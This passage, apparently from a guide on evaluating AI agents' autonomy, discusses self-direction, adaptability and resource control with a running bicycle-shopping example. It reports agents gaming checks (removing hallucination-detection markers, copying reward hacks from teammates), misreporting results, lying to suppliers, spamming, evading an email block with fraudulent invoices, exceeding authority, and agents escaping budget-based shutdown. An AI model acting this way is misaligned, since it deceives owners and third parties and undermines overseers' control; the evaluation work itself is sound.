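Jaeger's requirement doesn't help much in judging self-direction, because the chatbot, the workflow and the agent all fail it, though it may well mark an important difference between organisms and programs. It also doesn't fit human work well. A shop assistant whose manager asks for a comparison of five bicycles is doing an assigned task, yet has more self-direction than a colleague who reads from a script. Jaeger could rightly reply that the assistant took the job for reasons of their own, but the assistant has more self-direction in this task because they choose which bicycles to compare.

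Sarah Constantin (2023), in *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, doubted that such systems could properly pursue a goal at all, wherever it came from. She argued that agency requires a causal model of the world, because an agent must reason about the consequences of its actions, including actions it has not taken. She also argued that an agent must keep its goal when its way of representing the world changes. A chess engine that has learned from one format for recording the game generally cannot transfer its knowledge to another, whereas a person recognises the same game on a screen or a wooden board.

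The bicycle request can test both conditions. Suppose a shop shows bicycle A at $1,450 on one visit and $1,550 on the next, and the agent entered a different postcode each time. An agent with a usable causal model could change only the postcode and look again to see whether delivery explains the difference. For the other condition, suppose a shop lists bicycle B at $59 a month for 30 months, which comes to $1,770. An agent that keeps the same goal when the price is given in instalments should reject it, while an agent that merely looks for numbers below 1,500 will accept it.

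Readers of Constantin's post on the forum LessWrong debated the chess example. One pointed out that a programmer can attach an image-recognition network to a chess engine, which can then play from pictures of the board. Another replied that the connecting code would do the translation, and the engine would still accept only its old format. The same question arises for agents, where the scaffold often supplies something the model lacks.

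Mowshowitz agreed that AutoGPT lacked robust goals, and called this "a key and perhaps fatal weakness". But he expected that years of tinkering with the scaffold, the code around the models, would make their goals about as robust as a person's. He also could not see how a system could have a working model of the world without causality.

Later results support Mowshowitz's position on persistence. The Claude agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem kept to one goal for 11 days with the help of their scaffold. Their work is weaker evidence about changes of representation, because the goal was a single formal statement that stayed the same. The instalment plan is a better test of such changes and is easy to run.

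In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin wrote that she no longer stood by her 2023 post as written and expected the industry to build real minds sooner or later. She still thought the models of the time lacked something special about "agency" or "goal-seeking", but admitted she did not totally understand what it was. An evaluator cannot look for such a property in a log until someone describes it more precisely.

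The opposing view, that choosing the means is enough, is too broad on its own. It fits the bicycle agent, which decided to drop D and look up recalls, but it would also make a car's satnav highly self-directed, since the satnav picks every turn towards a destination the driver has set. The satnav's programmer has already defined the best route, perhaps as the quickest, while the bicycle request leaves "best" undefined. If the model ranks range above weight, it settles part of the goal as well as the means, and this may be the most important decision in the run for a buyer who lives on the fourth floor.

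Choosing the means is therefore the more useful standard for judging self-direction, as long as the evaluator also notes which criteria the user gave and which the model added. Constantin's conditions are still useful for separately judging how well the agent will keep to the goal without reminders.

### Common mistakes

Counting an agent's decisions is more informative than counting its steps. A decision here is a point at which the model had real alternatives and its choice changed the rest of the run. A workflow that extracts prices from 500 product pages calls the model 500 times, but its programmer chose every call. OpenClaw's heartbeat can run 48 times a day and end each time with "HEARTBEAT_OK". In the bicycle run, dropping D was a decision, but waiting for a slow page and loading it again was not.

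An agent may not follow the plan it writes. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then work through them in an ordinary agent loop. A program counted a run as a pass if it carried out every planned step in order, even with extra actions in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs passed, depending on the model and the benchmark. Runs with long plans passed much less often. With DeepSeek-V4 on a set of web tasks, the share fell from 73% for the shortest plans to 6% for plans of more than ten steps.

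The check is strict because one missing step fails the whole run, even if the agent had a good reason to depart from its plan. An evaluator should still take the subtasks from the actions in the log. If the bicycle agent's plan includes reading owners' reviews but the log shows no review page, the agent did not do that subtask.

Oota and colleagues also tried scaffolds that enforced the structure of the plan. The model still wrote the plans but had less freedom at each step. Success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld's household games and from 36% to 44% on a set of software repairs. Following the plan may not explain the whole gain, because the scaffold that did best on ALFWorld tried several plans and kept the most promising result.

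A system's name or description is not reliable evidence that it directs itself. "AutoGPT" has meant both a program whose model chose every command and a platform on which people build the workflow themselves by connecting blocks. Moltbook described itself as a network only for AI agents, but Li notes that anyone with an access key could post as a registered agent. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. Li examined six of the site's viral phenomena, including a religion and manifestos against humanity, and could not trace any of them to a clearly autonomous agent.

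An agent's settings matter as much as its name in judging its self-direction. If a user turns off OpenClaw's heartbeat, schedules no tasks and connects no outside triggers, the agent starts work only when somebody sends it a message, as a chatbot does.

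## Judging adaptability

People use "adaptability" to mean four different things: retrying a failed step, changing the plan, using memory of earlier runs, or changing the system's own prompts, stored skills, code or weights (the numbers inside a model that training sets). An agent can be good at one of these and incapable of another, so a claim that a product "adapts" means little unless the reader knows which kind is meant.

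| Kind of adaptation | What changes | How long the change lasts | On the bicycle request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying a failed step | The next attempt at that step | Until the step works or the agent gives up | A shop's page does not load, so the agent tries the shop's other address |
| Changing the plan | Later steps | The rest of the run | D's battery costs extra, so the agent looks for a replacement |
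| Using memory of earlier runs | The text in the prompt | As long as the notes exist | A note from last week reminds the agent to check for battery charges |
| Changing the system | Prompts, skills, code or weights | Until somebody or something reverses it | The agent writes a program that works out full prices, and uses it in every later run |

### Retrying and replanning

Retrying a failed step is adaptation only if the new request responds to the error. Many scaffolds use ordinary code to repeat a request after a network error, which is useful but involves no decision. In other cases, the scaffold puts the error message into the next prompt and the model writes another request. The agents of 2023 often repeated the same command almost word for word.

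*Reflexion* (2023), by Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, was one of the first papers to explain clearly how a language-model agent could correct itself. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator judges the attempt using a simple rule, a set of tests or another model call. If the attempt fails, the model writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do differently. The scaffold adds this text to the prompt for the next attempt at the same task. The agent completed 130 of the 134 household games in ALFWorld. Because it had up to 12 attempts at each game, this score isn't comparable with the first-attempt scores of the AutoGPT-style agents.

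Reflexion depends heavily on its evaluator. Its coding agent wrote its own tests and revised each program until it passed them. On one set of Python problems, this raised GPT-4's success rate from 80% to 91%. On another set, it lowered the rate from 80% to 77%, because wrong programs passed the agent's tests far more often there, so the agent stopped revising too soon.

When replanning, the model may drop, add or reorder the steps that come after the surprise. BabyAGI could do this after every task, but BabyCatAGI could not because it planned only once. The evidence in a log is a later step that makes sense only because of the surprise, such as a search for a fifth bicycle right after the agent discovers D's battery charge.

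A program can also handle a surprise because its programmer expected it. Lassiter and Bent describe "reactive" agents, an older design that responds to each condition with a fixed rule. They report the objection that these agents are not adaptable, because they can act only in situations that somebody considered beforehand. A workflow with a branch for hidden battery charges would handle D as well as the bicycle agent does, but the programmer would have done the adapting. A fair test therefore needs a surprise that the programmer did not plan for.

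### Memory and stored skills

An agent with memory of earlier runs saves text, such as a note that a certain shop sells batteries separately, and the scaffold adds it to a later prompt. The model itself does not change, so if someone deletes the notes, the agent loses what it gained from those runs.

Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saves working programs instead of notes. Wang, Xie and colleagues describe its loop in *Voyager* (2023). GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the character's situation, writes a program for it, runs it in the game and revises it using the error messages. A second GPT-4 call checks whether the task is complete. If it is, the scaffold stores the program in a skill library with an embedding of its description. For each new task, the scaffold retrieves the five most relevant skills, and new programs can call old ones.

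Voyager obtained 3.3 times as many different items as the best of the earlier agents tested, which included AutoGPT. The researchers then gave the agents four unfamiliar tasks in a new world. Voyager completed all four, and AutoGPT completed none. Without its skill library, Voyager still succeeded in nearly every run but took longer. At least on those four tasks, the library mainly saved time, and much of Voyager's success came from the rest of its loop.

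A stored skill changes the system more than a note does, because the agent can run it directly. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because a note that the scaffold inserts at the start of every run has the same effect as a line in the agent's instructions.

### Agents that change their own code or weights

The coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes both ideas further by editing its own scaffold. A program picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Working versions join the archive and can be modified further. The success rate on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, rose from 20% to 50% with the same underlying model.

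A self-modifying agent can also adapt to the scoring instead of the task. The same researchers tried rewarding versions that did not make up tool results. One version still made up results but got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect them.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes a model's weights. The model reads a passage, writes its own study material about it, and then trains on that material. Afterwards it correctly answered 47% of questions about the passages without having the passages in front of it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Later updates damaged what the model had learned from earlier ones, which is a serious problem for an agent meant to improve for months.

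In both projects, the system changed a great deal, but the researchers' code decided when to make a change and whether to keep it. The self-building BabyAGI framework gives the model somewhat more choice by letting it judge whether a request needs a new function. An evaluator can check for lasting adaptation by comparing the prompt files, skills, code and model version before and after a run. If they are identical and the agent has saved no notes, it will keep nothing it learned during the run.

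### A disturbance test

A successful run on an ordinary day says little about adaptability, since perhaps nothing went wrong. The evaluator can make something go wrong on purpose and compare the results with undisturbed runs. For the bicycle request, three disturbances would do:

1. After the third search, the search tool returns an error for the rest of the run. The tool for opening pages still works.
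2. A planted search result gives the price of bicycle E as $1,350 with the battery. The shop's own page gives $1,750.
3. After the tenth step, a message from the user lowers the limit from $1,500 to $1,200.

Every run should start with an empty memory and use the same model, prompt, tools and turn limit. Saved copies of the shops' pages keep real price changes from affecting the comparison. The evaluator then reads each log and counts the runs in which the agent noticed the disturbance (identified what was wrong), recovered (took a later action that dealt with the problem) and finished (left a page that meets the current request without breaking any of the user's rules).

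An agent may also stop and explain why it cannot finish. That deserves its own column, because it may be the best thing to do. These invented results come from 20 runs under each condition:

| Condition | Noticed | Recovered | Finished | Stopped and explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | not applicable | not applicable | 18 | 0 |
| Search tool removed | 20 | 14 | 13 | 5 |
| False search result | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
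| Limit lowered | 19 | 15 | 14 | 1 |

When the search tool failed, the agent noticed in every run, and in 14 it went on to open the shops' sites directly. The false price did much more harm because the agent noticed it in only 8 of 20 runs, though it recovered in 6 of those 8 (middle columns). This agent can repair its plan but often accepts false search results, so a rule to confirm each price on the shop's own page would probably help more than better planning.

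The evaluator should also plant a few results that are surprising but true, such as a real clearance price on a bicycle. Otherwise an agent that treats every low price as false would score well at detecting false results.

Lassiter and Bent's survey includes a measure that grades a recovery more finely, the Tool Dexterity Index. Each opportunity to use a tool earns 1 point for the best use, loses 1 for misuse, and loses half a point if the agent ignored a better tool. Suppose that, after the search tool fails, an agent has ten such opportunities and uses the best tool seven times, misuses one once and ignores a better one twice:

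```
(7 × 1) + (1 × -1) + (2 × -0.5) = 5
5 / 10 = 0.5
```

Somebody still has to decide which tool was best at each point, so two people should grade some of the same logs and compare their scores.

The three disturbances don't test memory. To test it, the evaluator can give the agent the same series of related requests twice, once keeping its notes between requests and once deleting them after each request. If the agent learns, its performance should improve more over the series when it keeps its notes.

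### How many runs are enough

Agents give different results on identical requests, so small differences may be luck. Suppose agent X finishes 14 of 20 disturbed runs and agent Y finishes 10. The 95% interval for the difference between two success rates p and q, with n runs each, is roughly:

```
(p - q) ± 1.96 × √( (p(1 - p) + q(1 - q)) / n )

0.20 ± 1.96 × √( (0.21 + 0.25) / 20 )  =  0.20 ± 0.30
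```

The true difference could be anything from 10 points in Y's favour to 50 points in X's, so these runs don't show that X is better. But the number of finished runs fell from 18 to 6 after the false search result. The interval for that drop is about 36 to 84 points, so 20 runs are enough to show that the false result hurt performance.

It is better to choose the number of runs beforehand. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, each agent needs about:

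```
n = 7.84 × (p(1 - p) + q(1 - q)) / (p - q)²
```

| Success rates to tell apart | Runs needed for each agent |
|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 20 |
| 70% and 50% | 91 |
| 70% and 60% | 353 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Ninety-one runs of the bicycle request would show only how the agents handle that request. For a conclusion about shopping research in general, the runs should cover a dozen or more different requests.

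### Epoch AI's office tasks

Evidence from real work suggests that current agents still struggle with open-ended tasks. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, in five areas that included graphic design, short research reports and experimental design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without human help.

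Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that called for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

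In a disturbance test, noticing a problem has to include identifying its cause. The agent in this run reported the empty answers, but it mistook its own error for a fact about the world, so it had no reason to raise the budget and try again.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. The six included the two top models on Epoch's own index of benchmarks, so a leading benchmark score doesn't guarantee that an agent's work will satisfy an employer.

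These are small studies of one organisation's work, and they grade the quality of the result, which depends on much besides adaptability. They also give the models a single attempt without outside comments, so they do not show how well the models would respond to criticism. This limitation is the motivation for Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a test of open-ended machine-learning research. An agent that starts behind another may overtake it by using feedback better, and a one-shot test would not show this.

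### Agents that learned to cheat from teammates

Other agents adapt readily, but in unwanted ways. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents pick up reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting its flaws. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents running on six commercial models, though about four fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna.

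Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were not allowed to write code to suit particular tests, and an agent that could not complete the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check had marked each program accepted or rejected, depending on whether it passed the visible tests.

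Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped, but not enough. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests two explanations, that the "accepted" label works as permission and that the record supplies a method. Both are probably right, since changing only the label made a large difference, but many agents also copied rejected cheats.

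To see whether the habit carried over, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record:

| How the second problem followed | Had seen an accepted cheat | Had seen an empty record | Difference, with rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same conversation (84 per group) | 70% cheated | 32% cheated | 38 points (24 to 52) |
| Fresh agent with the first agent's notes (168 per group) | 39% cheated | 32% cheated | 7 points (−3 to 17) |

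The intervals come from the formula above and don't account for the grouping of runs by problem. Cheating clearly carried over within a conversation, where the first problem was still in the context window. Little, if any, carried over through the notes. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The weights stayed fixed throughout. So the agents carried cheating to a new task, but the evidence for a lasting change is weak.

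The study also shows that the disturbance test can reward cheating. A faulty test is a disturbance, and an agent that cheats has noticed the obstacle, found a way round it and delivered a program that passes. An evaluator who counted passing programs as finished would give that agent full marks and give zero to Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The ranking reverses if the evaluator counts honest stops separately and checks finished work against the user's rules.

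For a team of agents, the evaluator should add a fourth disturbance, a bad example from a teammate. In the bicycle request, this could be an earlier page, labeled "accepted", that counts D as under $1,500 by leaving out the battery. Vaid's results on warnings suggest introducing the bad example early. A warning from an honest agent cut cheating to 20% when the record had no labels, but 82% still cheated after the same warning when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

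### Does autonomy require learning?

The bicycle agent replans when D turns out to be too expensive, but it has no memory, so it will have to discover this again next week. Some would therefore say it lacks full autonomy. Russell and Norvig's criterion supports this view, since an agent that learns nothing depends more on its designer's prior knowledge. In practice, too, if an agent repeats a mistake every week, a person has to correct it each time or rewrite its instructions, and so makes decisions the agent was supposed to make.

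The opposing argument judges autonomy by who makes the decisions. During its run, the bicycle agent chose the searches, the replacement and when to stop, whether or not it remembers those choices afterwards. A temporary worker who spends one day on the comparison and never returns has as much discretion that day as a permanent colleague. Learning can also occur with hardly any autonomy. A spam filter may learn from every message its owner marks, but it only decides which of two folders each message goes into.

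The second case is stronger for a single task. Russell and Norvig's wording is also hard to apply to language models, because nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from training that its developer arranged, and it is unclear whether that counts as the designer's knowledge or the model's own learning. But the practical argument is right about longer jobs. An agent that manages a shop's prices for a year will meet changes that no one listed at the start, and if it retains nothing, its owner will have to keep track of them.

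An evaluator can require only replanning to call an agent autonomous within a task, but require learning as well to call it autonomous in a continuing job. In a continuing job, an agent that saves its own notes and skills has more autonomy than one that needs a person to approve each of them, because that person decides what the agent learns. But if the agent saves its own notes, its owner has to check them as well as the work, because one bad lesson can affect every later run.

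## Judging control of resources

An agent can use a resource without controlling it. The bicycle agent searches the web because a programmer connected a search tool. It would have more control if it could decide how many searches to run, and still more if it could open an account with a second search service once the first stopped accepting requests. So for each resource, an evaluator has to determine whether the agent may use it ("use"), whether the agent decides how much to use ("discretion"), and whether it can obtain more ("acquisition").

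### Taking the inventory

Most of the resources an agent can use fall into eight kinds: tools, files, network access, accounts and passwords, money, computing time, memory, and other agents that it can start or direct. The scaffold's list of tools is the place to start, but much of what the agent can use depends on the permissions of the login it runs under, the billing settings and the passwords on the machine.

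The inventory below covers the first version of BabyAGI, AutoGPT as of April 2023, and a typical current coding agent running on a programmer's own computer. Coding agents' settings differ a lot, so the last column is only a starting point for judging a particular one.

| Resource | BabyAGI | AutoGPT | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | None | Chooses among 19 commands; can write new programs | Chooses among the tools supplied; can write scripts and often install software |
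| Files | None | Reads, writes and deletes them; can create more | Edits the project's files; may need permission for other folders |
| Network | Only the script's own calls to outside services | Searches and opens pages as often as it likes | Often limited to approved sites |
| Accounts and passwords | The script holds the keys; the model cannot use them | No command for opening accounts; the shell may reach saved passwords | Uses logins that the user has connected |
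| Money | Pays for model calls at a rate the code sets | Each step adds to the bill; the model decides how many steps to take | The same, often up to a limit |
| Computing time | Three model calls per cycle, without end | Decides when to finish; can start other programs | Decides when to finish, up to a limit; can start other programs |
| Memory | Code saves everything and selects what returns | Code manages the stored memory; the model decides what to save in files | Often decides which notes to keep |
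| Other agents | None | Starts, messages and deletes helpers | Often starts helpers, up to a limit |

BabyAGI's model wrote its own task list but controlled almost none of these resources. AutoGPT's model had discretion over nearly all of them, but only in continuous mode.

Some resources give an agent access to others. AutoGPT's shell command was one entry in a list of 19, but it could give the model access to any file, program or saved password available to the user's login. Similarly, an email address lets an agent open accounts on many websites, and a payment card lets it buy what those websites sell. An evaluator therefore has to consider what each resource gives access to, because simply counting tools would give the shell command the same weight as the command for reading a file.

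### A spending cap

Suppose the user allows the bicycle agent $6 for calls to its model, and each step costs $0.24, as in the AutoGPT example:

```
$6.00 / $0.24 per step = 25 steps
```

The agent is allowed to use the money, and it has discretion because the model decides how to divide the 25 steps among searching, checking and writing. Nothing the agent writes can raise the 25-step cap, because the company that supplies the model enforces it in its billing software.

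A limit in the prompt works only if the model follows it. AutoGPT's prompt mentioned that commands had a cost but gave no price. Newer prompts can be more specific. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the prompt for Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business, includes a price of $100 per million output tokens. A stated price may help a model economise, but it doesn't prevent the model from overspending.

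Even an enforced cap limits only the spending it counts. The $6 cap applies to model calls, not to credit card purchases. A limit on each purchase is also much weaker than a limit on the total, because ten $19 purchases would each pass a $20 limit but cost $190 in total.

### Do resources belong to autonomy or to impact?

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein et al., 2025), which proposes rating agents from their code, puts most resources under "impact". Impact depends on the actions a system can take and the environment it can reach, including its access to the internet, memory and computing power. The paper rates human supervision separately, as "oversight". A good argument for separating the two is that an agent might make the same decisions with $20,000 as with $20, but its mistakes could cost a thousand times as much.

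On the opposing view, an agent that has to ask for every resource does not direct itself. Händler (2023) comes close to this position in *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment*. His taxonomy rates the autonomy of multi-agent systems on 12 aspects of their design. These aspects are grouped under four viewpoints, one of which is how a system interacts with tools and data. A system that organises this interaction itself rates as more autonomous than one that follows its programmer's fixed arrangement.

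Answering the three questions in the inventory settles much of this dispute. If the owner raises the budget from $20 to $20,000, the agent's possible impact grows, but the owner and the agent make the same decisions as before. If the owner instead stops approving each payment, the budget stays at $20, but the agent now decides how to spend it. Judgements of autonomy should therefore consider discretion and acquisition, leaving the size of the resource to judgements of possible harm.

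Limits on an agent's decisions can't always be separated from limits on its impact. An agent with money for only one step cannot replan, so a very small budget restricts both. Cihon and colleagues draw the distinction differently, because they count impact as one part of autonomy. They also classify the unlimited creation of helper agents under oversight, although helpers are a resource too.

An agent that must ask for permission can still be self-directed. Similarly, a shop's buyer who needs a signature for each order may still choose the products, suppliers and quantities. If the manager signs everything, the requirement hardly restricts the buyer.

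### Making money as the ultimate test

In 2023 Amjad Masad, the head of the coding company Replit, said that "the ultimate test for an LLM agent is to make money." People were already connecting AutoGPT to bitcoin wallets, though Mowshowitz implied that they risked losing their bitcoins.

Mowshowitz asked what would count as passing the proposed test. The agent would have to make a profit, preferably by legal means and without a severe limit on how much it could earn. He also asked how much direction the agent had needed at the start and whether its strategy would still work if circumstances changed. An agent that met these conditions might reinvest its gains and seek other resources and power, so he invited people to say in advance whether such a success would worry them.

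Money suits a test of acquisition because it is easy to count and buys most of the other resources in the inventory. But profit mainly reflects capability, along with some luck. The useful evidence about autonomy in these experiments is the record of who controlled the money, which an evaluator can examine whether the business succeeded or failed.

### Vending-Bench: a simulated year with $500

The best-known version of the test is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses. An agent receives $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the season, the weather and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the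 agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

The second version added problems that Andon Labs had encountered with real machines. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or substitute worse goods, and even a trusted supplier can go out of business. Deliveries can arrive late, and customers can demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The best-performing agents use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by bargaining or changing suppliers.

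Three results from September 2026 show the range among strong models. The balances are simulated, but Andon Labs paid the fees in real money, as Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports:

| Model | Average final balance | Share of a strong human result | Fees for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% | $104 |
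| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% | $476 |

The third column uses Andon Labs' estimate, cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Nobody has shown that a person would earn that much, so the percentages are rough. Progress has been fast. Grok 4.3 finished with $35, and Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537.

The agents were largely free to choose how to get better prices, and some lied. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 per soda but told a second that it paid $1.00, a price it had tried and failed to get from the first. The second supplier matched the $1.00 price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up, a sensible precaution against mistaking a memory failure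 for dishonesty.

The benchmark scores agents only on their final balance, so a discount an agent gets by lying counts as much as one it gets by honest bargaining. An owner who read only the balance could not tell whether the agent running the business had lied.

An agent that thinks its money is imaginary also may not treat real money in the same way. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the run. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took a customer's complaint for an exam question. It was partly right, since the benchmark includes such difficulties on purpose. It also placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts.

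### Project Vend: a shop with human approval for purchases

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real customers. In the first phase of Project Vend, an agent nicknamed Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

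The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent, Claudius, received a web browser, software for keeping track of customers, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could create payment links to collect money from customers. It still had no way to pay suppliers, so that a person would have to approve each purchase.

Much like the buyer who needs a signature, Claudius could not make payments but had a great deal of discretion over products and prices. The approval requirement covered only spending, so Claudius could still lose money by selling a tungsten cube for less than it cost. An evaluator should look at income and discounts as carefully as at spending.

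To limit the discounts, Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive and required its approval for financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the refunds and doubled the store credits. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. In one message about a $15,000 sales target, it miscalculated the remaining amount by $64. On some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence".

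A second agent is therefore a poor substitute for a spending cap. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic concluded that it had many of the same weaknesses. The billing software that enforces a cap is much less intelligent than Cash, but customers can't persuade it to make exceptions.

Other changes worked better. Anthropic prompted Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and it then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. By the end of the phase, the business rarely had a week at a loss and had expanded to New York and London.

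Claudius also tried to use resources it had no authority to use. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to recruit that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It had no permission to hire anyone, but it could make the offer because it could send messages. It withdrew the offer when another employee objected.

Journalists at The Wall Street Journal later tested their own Claudius and persuaded it to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). In practice, anyone who could persuade the agent shared its discretion over the stock.

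Within a year, the office vending machine had led to whole shops and cafés, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). Andon Labs leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that business was good after two weeks. Another agent, Luna, received $100,000 for a shop in San Francisco and hired human staff, according to *World's first AI store manager*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a reporter's account that the shop was losing money fast by September.

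Luna's staff belong in the inventory alongside other agents, because Luna, an AI store manager, could direct and dismiss them. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed one worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but first had to be reminded of the relevant policy, which it had written itself and then forgotten.

### Agents with bank accounts and payment cards

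Some experiments in 2026 let agents make payments without any human approval. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent called Saul took over an iPhone app with 61 users. Saul had administrator rights on its own computer, an email address, a bank account containing $250 and a virtual card with another $100. It was instructed to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours and 1,129 tool calls, it had $250.50 left, five more users and no new revenue.

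The same lab then gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible. None earned anything, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then turned to the invoicing service of the payment company Stripe to reach people, and billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. The lab cancelled the invoices immediately.

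Qwen's invoices are a clear case of an agent trying to acquire a resource. After losing access to email, the agent used Stripe invoices to get round the block. An inventory that listed Stripe only as a way to receive payments would have left out its ability to send messages.

Computing was by far the largest cost, and the agents did not pay for it from their budgets. The seven agents had $2,100 between them and spent about $360 of it, while their model calls cost around $2,800:

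```
($2,800 + $360) / 7 agents = about $451 per agent
```

Mowshowitz's condition is that an agent should pay its costs, which would have required each agent to earn about $451. Saul also had unlimited tokens. Such agents control real payments but depend on someone else for the resource they use most. If an agent paid for its model calls from its own earnings, its owner could no longer count on stopping it by letting the budget run out.

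### What an agent may use and what it does use

The newest of these tests shows how differently agents can behave with the same permissions. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think of their own businesses and compete for real profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models started five businesses each on 30 November 2026 and ran them for 77 hours. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser and email, and could start helper agents. All 15 lost money, even without counting the cost of computing.

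Adding each model's revenue to its losses gives a rough figure for what it spent:

| Model | Available per business | Spent per business | Sales in total | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $1,000 | $89 | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1,000 | $342 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $1,000 | $282 | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent very little. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and asked for human help 21 times. Fable made nearly all the sales, with products such as funeral programmes and reports for building permits. It spent the most per business, although it had ordered cautiously in the simulated vending test. The two tests differ in too many ways to show that using real money caused the change, but a single test is a poor guide to how freely a model will spend.

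An agent's permission to use $1,000 is the same whether it spends $89 or $342. An evaluator who looked only at the log would rate Astra's control of money as low, even though Astra could have spent as much as the others. The log is still needed because the permissions don't show how the agents' behaviour differed.

An agent may also do more than anyone has authorised. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to do so. If a model has trouble staying within its authorised tasks, a list of those tasks does not reliably describe what it will do.

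It helps to keep three separate records: what the owner has authorised, what the agent's access makes possible, and what appears in the log. Suppose the bicycle agent now has to buy the bicycle it recommends:

| Resource | Authorised | Possible | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | One bicycle under $1,500 | Any purchases up to $2,000 in total | A bicycle at $1,420 and a $15 subscription to a review site |
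| Email | Messages to shops | Messages to anyone, and new accounts | Four messages to shops; one new account |
| Helper agents | Up to three | Any number | None |

The agent stayed below $1,500 in total, so someone checking only the balance would find nothing wrong. The second column next to the log shows that it bought something and opened an account without permission. It did have permission to start helpers, but didn't start any.

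A clean log is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent has exceeded its authority in none of n independent runs, the highest rate that is still consistent with this result at the usual 95% level is:

```
1 - 0.05^(1/n)

n = 20:    14%
n = 300:    1%
```

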